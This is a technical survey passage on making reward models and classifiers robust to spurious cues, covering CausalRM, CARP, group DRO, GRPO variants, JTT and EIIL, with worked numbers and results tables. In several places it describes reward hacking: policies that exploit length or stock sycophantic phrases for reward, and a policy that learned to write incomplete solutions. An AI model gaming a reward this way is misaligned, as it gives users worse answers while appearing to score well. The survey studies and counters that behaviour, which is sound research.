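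*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the phrase is added to each answer independently, it appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. When just one answer has the phrase, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 that it is the preferred one. A reward model that had only this cue to use would add ln 16, or about 2.8, to the reward of any answer with the phrase.

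The policy π is then trained to maximise

$$\mathbb E\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises distance from the starting model π_ref. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^{r/β}. A bonus of δ for a cue therefore multiplies the odds of that cue by e^{δ/β}, if the answers are otherwise equally good. With β = 0.1, a bonus of only 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148. A phrase that the starting model used in 20% of its answers would then appear in 97%.

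A classifier's error matters only on the inputs where it occurs, but training a policy against a reward model moves the policy towards the reward model's errors. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy gets high rewards without giving better answers.

Early remedies mostly dealt with length. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output to reward the policy. More recent methods aim at a wider range of cues by changing the preference pairs, the loss or the internal representation.

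### Changing the preference pairs

In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues add new pairs to the training data to help the reward model distinguish signals that depend on how an answer relates to its prompt from artifacts, such as length, that do not. They report that the extra pairs improved both the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained with it.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues propose a related method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Instead of naming the spurious cues, as is usually required, the developer names the attributes that should matter, such as factuality. Crome then creates two kinds of answer pair. In the first, the answers differ along one of the named attributes, so their rewards should differ too. Pairs of the second kind are labelled as ties, so training penalises any difference in reward.

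Some of the ties come from replacing the prompt with an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the longer one should not receive a higher reward. A model that adds reward for length would violate the tie by scoring the longer answer higher.

However, a network could satisfy these ties and still reward length if it counted length only when an answer fits the question. The first kind of pair has a different risk, because the edit that makes an answer more factual may also make it longer.

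### Penalising dependence on the cue

Wang and colleagues instead keep the pairs and add the maximum mean discrepancy penalty of Veitch and colleagues to the loss. They call the result a Causal Reward Model. For length, they sort the answers into M bins and penalise differences between the distributions of reward P_m in the bins:

$$-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

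This is the unconditional version. A conditional version applies the penalty to preferred and rejected answers separately.

They tested both penalties on Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model. For sycophancy, they built 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20%. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

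The advantage of the conditional version is what the analysis of Veitch and colleagues predicts, since the label generated the cue here.

But the result is weaker evidence about sycophancy than it appears, because the user's suggested answer was always correct. Agreeing was therefore right, and the test measures the use of a stock phrase. The measure is also lenient. If the policy used the phrase equally often on every prompt, a score of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of answers contained it, since 0.968⁵⁰ is about 0.198. The rate surely differs between prompts, but the score does not show that the phrase became rare.

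To test length bias, Wang and colleagues trained on the Alpaca instruction data. They report that their method achieved a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. Shorter answers also ranked higher with a larger λ. They interpret this as reduced bias, although a preference for short answers would also be a bias.

Wang and colleagues also tested the conditional and unconditional penalties on reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as price. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy. On film reviews that mentioned the concept, the ordinary model's accuracy averaged 74%; the conditional penalty lowered this to 58%, while the unconditional one raised it to 88%. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 67% to 82%, while the unconditional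 one lowered it to 65%. Wang and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work, so developers have little guidance on which version to use.

The last test used conversations that mention demographic attributes, sorted into 60 bins. The average discrimination score for the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. GPT-4's ratings of general usefulness changed little.

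### Splitting the representation

The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, does not require anyone to name the cue. It takes the language model's internal summary of the prompt and answer, h, and encodes it as two lists of numbers: a "causal" part z^c with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part z^nc with 512. Only z^c feeds the reward. The objective is

$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}(z^c)+\lambda_2\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda_3\mathrm{KL}(z^{nc})-\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

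- L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from z^c.
- The KL terms limit how much information each part can hold.
- The squared distance makes the two parts together retain enough information to reconstruct h.
- L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, the adversary, which learns to predict the preferred answer from z^nc. The model adjusts z^nc to make that prediction fail.

It is unclear why this objective should remove a shortcut. Suppose longer answers win 70% of the training pairs. Using length then reduces L_pref, which favours keeping it in z^c. Length also helps the adversary, so the last term pushes it out of z^nc. The limit on information removes what doesn't help to predict the labels, which doesn't include length in this case.

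Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are recoverable, but the proof assumes several environments and a representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. The objective does not use environments, and Lin and colleagues showed that the spurious feature cannot in general be identified from pooled data.

The experiments nevertheless show a clear improvement on known cues. For dialogue, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, modified to include the planted phrase described above. In the test, the phrase appeared at random in preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model identified the preferred answer in 59.2% of pairs, and CausalRM in 70.6%. ODIN scored 66.7% and the penalty of Wang and colleagues 67.1%, even though the team had specified the cue for both.

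Much of the gain seems to come from limiting information. A version with a single compressed representation, equivalent to the earlier method InfoRM, reached 66.8% accuracy. Removing both KL terms from CausalRM reduced its accuracy to 46.0%, while removing the adversary reduced it to 67.3%.

For mathematics, the team used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They sorted the correct solutions in the test set into bins by length and calculated the average reward in each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 with CausalRM, 0.09 with the penalty of Wang and colleagues, 0.12 with ODIN, 0.13 without the adversary and 0.14 with the single compressed representation. The baselines generally gave lower rewards to longer solutions, so length bias does not always favour long answers.

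They then trained policies with PPO. The table also includes GoalRM, which trains the reward model's representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. "Familiar" problems come from the same sources as the training data.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy, familiar | Reward accuracy, unfamiliar | Policy accuracy, familiar | Policy accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | n/a | n/a | 66.9% | 80.0% |
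| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's policy was the most accurate, but its lead over GoalRM was only 1.1 to 1.5 points. In dialogue without the planted phrase, an AI judge preferred its answers in 54.8% of familiar cases and those of the ordinary reward model's policy in 12.1%. Two other AI judges also favoured CausalRM's policy. These comparisons do not adjust for answer length, which can also influence automatic judges.

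### CARP, from input to reward

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the intended feature instead. Their method, CARP, measures how well an answer reflects the intention of its prompt:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models.
2. Pass each answer through Llama-3 8B and a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes the model's internal state with a small number of active features, here 192. Call the result u.
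3. Train a linear decoder to predict x, the model's internal representation of the prompt, from u.
4. Score any answer by the decoder's error, s = ‖L̂u + b̂ − x‖². A low score means that the prompt is easy to recover from the answer.
5. Compute s for both answers in each preference pair and train the reward model with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_w-r_l)+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big).$$

The four answers share the prompt's intention but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the intention. In a test where GPT-4o mini made answers longer or more flattering, the original answer scored lower than the altered one in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% with one answer per prompt, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

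Suppose the ordinary loss would lead to a reward difference of 1 between two answers, and k(s_w − s_l) is −0.5 because the preferred answer fits the prompt better. The reward difference must now be 1.5 to give the same loss. In general, r + ks takes the place of the reward in the ordinary loss, so an ideal training run would give

$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y)=r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y)-k\,s(x,y).$$

This equation also shows a limitation of CARP, which keeps any bonus the ordinary model gives for length and can only outweigh it. That works if padding an answer also raises s.

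The score s does not measure quality either. It was lower for the preferred answer in 48.7% of test pairs, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the score does not copy the annotators' biases. But a factually wrong answer on the right topic can score well, and a refusal to answer a harmful question can look off-topic. They therefore switch the extra term off when s_w exceeds s_l by more than a threshold. When the threshold was so high that the term was almost never switched off, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 79.1% to 65.7%.

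They trained Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 70,000 preference pairs, and ran a modified version of RRM on the same data. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
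| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

CARP's lead over RRM is small, and RRM was ahead with the 2-billion-parameter model, at 75.5% to 74.5%. Lu and colleagues also chose k by comparing scores on RewardBench itself, which favours their method.

The test for length bias used answers that were lengthened and then shortened again without changing their content. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model split 24.6% to 75.4% between the two versions, while CARP's split was nearly even, at 48.0%. CARP also rewarded on-topic answers more highly than answers that drifted off-topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

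The effect on generated text was much smaller. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, rather than training a policy. The answers became about 3% shorter. The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

### Unnamed cues and stronger optimisation

A reward model can become less sensitive to one cue and still have another serious fault. InfoRM, for example, was more robust than the ordinary model to the planted phrase and only slightly less accurate on pairs of mathematical solutions. But training a policy against it reduced the policy's accuracy on familiar problems from 66.9% to 48.0%. The policy had learned to write incomplete solutions without the required final answer, which neither the phrase test nor the length test would detect.

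Yang and colleagues also ran a test that could have revealed the problem. They replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged. The reward fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with the ordinary model and only 29.1% with InfoRM. It therefore seems at least as important to check that a reward model responds to the intended feature as to check that it ignores a list of cues.

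Length is a difficult cue to remove because it sometimes reflects quality. For example, a proof that omits a necessary step is shorter and worse. If longer answers are better on average, a reward with the same distribution at every length cannot fully reflect that difference in quality. CausalRM's figure of 0.03 is easier to interpret because it covers only correct solutions, where length should matter less. In open-ended advice, an equally low figure could mean that the model gives complete answers too little reward. An average can also hide opposite effects, as with the actors' names in film reviews.

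Later papers provide some independent evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty of Wang and colleagues improved accuracy with the planted phrase by 7.9 points over the ordinary model. Lu and colleagues found that RRM improved overall accuracy but made safety judgements worse. Both teams were testing these methods as competitors to their own, and Lu and colleagues had to modify RRM. The results above for CausalRM and CARP come from the teams that developed them.

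The optimisation in these experiments was also fairly mild. Choosing the best of eight answers can make any particular answer at most eight times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can increase its probability far more. Wang and colleagues ran PPO for one or two epochs, and Yang and colleagues for one. During that epoch, CausalRM's rewards kept tracking the share of correct answers, which could be measured because mathematics answers can be verified. With the other reward models, accuracy declined to varying degrees. A stronger test would train for well over one epoch to see whether the policy eventually learns to exploit a cue that CausalRM still rewards.

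## Training for the worst group

Most of the methods described so far add a penalty to the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss on the group where the loss is highest. It therefore needs a group label for every training example, although the trained model doesn't need these labels to make predictions.

### The objective and the algorithm

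If L_g is the average loss on group g, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the most damaging choice of q puts all the weight on the worst group.

The second form leads to a practical algorithm, in which training adjusts the weights and the model together. Sagawa and colleagues repeat four steps:

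1. Pick a group g at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose the four groups of animal pictures have the invented losses below, the weights start equal, and η_q is 0.1. The picture sampled in step 1 is a cow on sand. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305, which brings the total of the weights to 1.055. Dividing by that total gives the group a weight of 0.289, so the gradient step on the picture is 0.289 times its usual size.

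| Group | Loss | Weight before | Weight after this update | Weight after ten visits to every group, at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.09 |
| Camels on sand | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.09 |
| Cows on sand | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.60 |
| Camels on grass | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.22 |

Under ERM, cows on sand would supply only 2.5% of the updates, and the average loss over the 1,000 pictures would look low, at 0.17. In practice the losses change during training, and as the model improves on cows on sand, the weight moves to whichever group is now worst.

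Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the single worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their gradual version has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T after T steps. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups may require a little over four times as many steps. Each pass through the data takes about as long as under ERM.

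### Why it first failed in large networks

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If the loss is zero on every example, it is zero in every group, and reweighting the groups does not change it. The model is then optimal for both ERM and group DRO.

A network that classifies every training picture correctly may still do badly on new pictures from a rare group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and its training error was zero in all four groups. On new pictures, it misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water, but 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. The worst-group error therefore came entirely from poor generalisation, which an objective based on training losses doesn't measure.

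On CelebA, group DRO accordingly had the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. Waterbirds was an exception, with 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but group DRO's weights may have influenced which features the network learned before the losses vanished.

### What regularisation changes

*Regularisation* is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues used two kinds. One was a stronger penalty λ‖θ‖² on the size of the network's weights, with λ raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the image data or three passes through the text data.

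A regularised network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With a strong regularisation penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on the rare group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5% or above in every group. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's advantage on the rare group carried over to new pictures.

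The table gives the original 2019 test results. The image network was ResNet-50 and the text model was BERT. MultiNLI, also called MNLI, is the sentence-pair dataset with the negation cue. Each of its three labels is split by whether a negation word is present, which gives six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

| Dataset | Training | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
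|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
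| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone didn't help, and it lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. A strong weight penalty also failed to improve BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

Even a regularised network generalises less well from small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size to each loss:

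$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big],$$

where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Training then treats the small group as worse until its loss is 0.23 lower. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

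### How it differs from reweighting and from IRM

A simpler way to use group labels is to fix each group's weight before training, usually by sampling every group equally often. If the loss is convex, there is a fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution is a minimiser of the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that such weights may not exist for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

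A simplified version has two groups and three possible models. Model A has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, model B has the reverse, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects C. But for any fixed weights, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting never selects C. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

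Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each one for worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | Equal sampling, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

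Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports later scores in which group DRO has a narrower lead on images and is at most 1.6 points ahead of resampling on each of four datasets. Many of these figures come from a 2023 benchmark.

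IRM uses different information and aims at a different guarantee:

| Method | What it needs | What it offers if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Group labels and a choice of weights | A low average loss on one chosen mixture of the groups |
| Group DRO | Group labels | A low loss on every mixture of the groups |
| IRM | Environments in which the spurious link varies | For linear models and enough varied environments, a classifier that stays optimal in new environments |

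If the loss is at most 0.1 in each of the four animal groups, it is at most 0.1 on any mixture of them, even one in which every cow stands on sand. An equal-weight average of 0.1 guarantees less, because one group could have a loss of 0.4 and the others zero. Losses measured on the training data support these conclusions about new examples only if the model generalises within each group.

Group DRO offers no such bound for a cow on snow, which belongs to none of the four groups. Nor does it offer one if the pictures within a group change, for instance because a new camera makes all cows on sand look darker. IRM is meant to extend to unseen environments, but the conditions for its guarantee are much harder to meet.

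### Choosing the groups

Group DRO's ability to correct a spurious correlation depends on how an analyst divides the data into groups. If the only groups were "cows" and "camels", any mixture of the two would still have 95% of each animal on its usual background.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) quantifies this with the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For each way of grouping the data, it computes the smallest divergence from an unbiased distribution that reweighting the groups can achieve. In the animal example, this is 0.49 with groups based on the animal alone and 0 with all four groups. In the paper's experiments, this smallest divergence correlated strongly with performance on unbiased test data, for both group DRO and resampling. The pattern persisted on a digit dataset when the share of examples that followed the spurious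 correlation fell from 87.5% to 77.5%.

The groups don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy across the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. Approximate groups help if an analyst can record something close to the spurious feature, but not if nobody suspects the feature. Some later methods infer the groups from the data instead.

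### Label noise and very small groups

Group DRO gives more weight to a group with high loss, whether the model has neglected that group or its labels are wrong. Suppose that in a yes/no task, a fifth of one group's labels are random mistakes. Unless the model memorises the mistakes, its average log loss on that group can't fall below about 0.50. Another group might have a loss of 0.4 that more training could reduce to 0.1, but the noisy group would keep most of the weight. Subtracting each group's unavoidable loss would correct this, but requires estimating that loss first. If the network memorises the wrong labels, the losses vanish and the original failure returns.

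Very small groups cause problems in both training and tuning. A network can memorise 56 pictures without learning what distinguishes a waterbird, and the size allowance only roughly compensates for this. If a validation group also had 56 pictures, a measured accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, more than the difference between many of the methods. Waterbirds avoids this with a balanced validation set, which was possible only because its pictures are artificial. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. A group with no examples can't contribute to the objective.

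Having the right groups doesn't ensure a full correction either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used group DRO to repair networks that had already learned a shortcut. Group DRO usually worked better than retraining only the last layer, but took more computation. On one synthetic dataset, the biased network misclassified nearly all the minority examples, and group DRO corrected only about half of them.

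### Preference optimisation in language models

In recent work on language models, the groups are usually kinds of people, levels of difficulty or tasks, rather than combinations of a label and a spurious cue. These studies therefore mainly measure how evenly a model performs. A model could do equally well on every task and still rely on a shortcut that works in all of them. To target a preference for long answers, for example, a developer could make a separate group of the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer.

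*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group objective to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward from the model's probabilities, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, and uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The groups were sets of annotators with different preferences, and the algorithm gave more weight to groups with higher cumulative loss. On global opinion data, it improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced the differences between groups.

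Their method adds the group's identity to the prompt so the model can answer each group differently. This suits the goal of serving people who disagree, but when the goal is to remove a shortcut, the model should usually give the same answer whatever the value of the cue.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, point out that group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that the data within each group stay the same. Their version of DPO guards against three kinds of change:

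- The group proportions may move a limited distance from those in training. With two groups at 90% and 10% and a limit of 0.2, the minority's weight can rise to 30%, whereas ordinary group DRO could raise it to 100%.
- The prompts may change. Training imitates this by shifting their internal representations in the direction that increases the loss.
- Some of the preference labels may be wrong. Training guards against this by penalising large reward differences between the two answers.

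The label protection partly addresses the noise problem. If up to 10% of the labels may flip, the robust loss for a reward difference m > 0 is −log σ(m) + 0.1m. This loss is smallest at m = 2.2, where the model predicts the recorded preference with 90% confidence, so training no longer rewards certainty about every label.

Jian and Yang also prove a bound on the estimation error for a simplified class of models. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many examples in that group. They report results better than or competitive with those of standard and robust DPO methods under several kinds of distribution shift. They aim for good performance under such shifts in general rather than the removal of a particular cue.

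### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers often use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) to train language models to reason. In GRPO, "group" instead means a set of answers to one prompt. The model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes those that score above average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, whether right or wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, apart from any separate penalty for moving away from the starting model.

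Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort prompts into bins by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts. A prompt can change bins as the model improves. The method gives exponentially more weight to bins with higher average loss L_b, which approximates minimising

$$\frac1\eta\log\sum_b e^{\eta L_b}.$$

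This is a smooth version of the worst-bin loss. With ten bins and η = 10, it exceeds that loss by at most 0.23.

They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of eight answers was right. With their method instead of GRPO, the figure rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that used class-based groups, and 39.6% with their method.

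A second variant left the weights alone and changed how many answers the model wrote for prompts in each bin. It gained about as much, so part of the benefit may come from focusing on informative prompts rather than from the worst-group objective. Panaganti and colleagues measure accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks, which doesn't show whether the models rely less on shortcuts.

In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), Ramesh, Ji and colleagues use whole tasks as groups, including Countdown number puzzles, Zebra logic puzzles and ARC pattern problems. They point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both when the model gets every answer right and when it gets every answer wrong. If the loss sets the weights, a task the model fails completely can look the same as one it has mastered, so they use each task's average reward instead. Their objection seems to apply to Panaganti and colleagues, whose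 weights depend on the GRPO loss.

They also found that strict worst-task training put almost all the weight on one task for long periods and neglected the others. Their remedy takes recent improvement into account, so if two tasks have the same reward but only one is still improving, the stalled task gets more weight.

Even well-chosen weights may have little effect if many prompts give no gradient because all their responses receive the same score. Suppose a batch contains 50 ARC problems and 50 Countdown problems. If 80% of the ARC prompts and 20% of the Countdown prompts give no gradient, 10 useful ARC prompts and 40 useful Countdown prompts remain, so ARC supplies a fifth of the useful prompts despite having half the weight. Ramesh and colleagues therefore construct each batch so that the prompts left after filtering match the intended proportions.

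In experiments with three and nine tasks, their method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that already filters out prompts whose sampled answers all receive the same score. Average accuracy remained competitive, and with three tasks the method needed half as many training steps to reach 50% accuracy on the worst task.

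## Reducing shortcut use without group labels in training

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and these labels are often expensive to collect. Several methods instead train a first model that is likely to learn the shortcut, then use its behaviour to guess which examples belong to the rare groups.

### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version known as JTT:

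1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of steps T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a final model on a data set that repeats each of those examples λ_up times and includes all the others once.

The first model has to stop early, because a large network would eventually fit every training example and leave no errors to collect.

If the first model labels the 1,000 animal pictures by background alone, its errors are exactly the 50 pictures on unusual backgrounds. Setting λ_up to 19 repeats each of these 19 times, which makes them as numerous as the other 950, so the background no longer predicts the label. But with λ_up above 171, the reverse rule, "grass means camel", is right more than 90% of the time and becomes a better shortcut than the animal's shape. λ_up therefore needs tuning. Liu and colleagues choose T and λ_up by worst-group accuracy on a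 small validation set that has group labels.

They tested JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". Across the four datasets, JTT's worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It also did much better than CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss on a fixed fraction of examples, those with the highest current loss.

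### Training a biased and a debiased network together

In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues train two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q<1.$$

The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.05 keeps 12%. Training therefore concentrates on examples the network already predicts well, which strengthens whatever rule it learned first.

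The second network uses the ordinary loss, but weights each example by

$$\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B+\log p_D},$$

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the biased and debiased networks give to the correct label. For a cow on grass with p_B = 0.9 and p_D = 0.7, the weight is 0.23. For a cow on sand with p_B = 0.05 and p_D = 0.4, it is 0.77.

Liu and colleagues found that this method did worse than JTT. They also argue that alternating updates between the two networks generally makes training less stable.

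### Searching for environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). It produces environments for a method such as IRM:

1. Train a reference model f, normally with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities until f violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible.
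3. Train a new model with an invariant learning method on the resulting environments.

With the IRMv1 penalty, the second step is

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e=1}^{2}\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\ \frac1n\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|^2,\qquad q_i(1)+q_i(2)=1.$$

If f relies on the background, its outputs are too small for pictures where the background matches the label and too large for the rest. These errors largely cancel in the pooled data, but they add to the penalty if the two kinds of picture are in separate environments. The search therefore tends to separate pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand from those of cows on sand and camels on grass.

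Other invariance objectives can replace the IRM penalty, according to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a later account of the method. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes an alternative called HRM, which alternates between improving its clusters of examples and learning an invariant predictor.

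### When inferred groups support invariant learning

JTT, Learning from Failure and EIIL all assume that the first model learns the shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how much depends on this. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of a two-class data set, and the first model's answer follows that feature with probability 1 − ε. Among the model's errors, the share of examples where feature and label disagree is then

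$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With ρ = 0.95, this share is 100% at ε = 0, 72% at ε = 0.02 and 32% at ε = 0.1. The formula uses the same probability of departing from the shortcut for common and rare groups. If the model departs from the shortcut mainly by recognising the animal, it makes fewer errors on common pictures, so the share is higher.

Mislabelled pictures are also among the errors that JTT upweights. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the background matches the true animal 95% of the time, half the errors of a model that uses only the background are mislabelled pictures of animals on their usual background. JTT would give them the same extra weight as correctly labelled cows on sand.

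Invariant learning also requires the intended feature to be equally reliable in both inferred environments. This holds in the cow example if shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time on any background and the reference model uses only the background. But if the reference model uses shape, EIIL separates the pictures where shape predicts the label correctly from those where it is misleading. The invariant learner then discards shape because it looks spurious.

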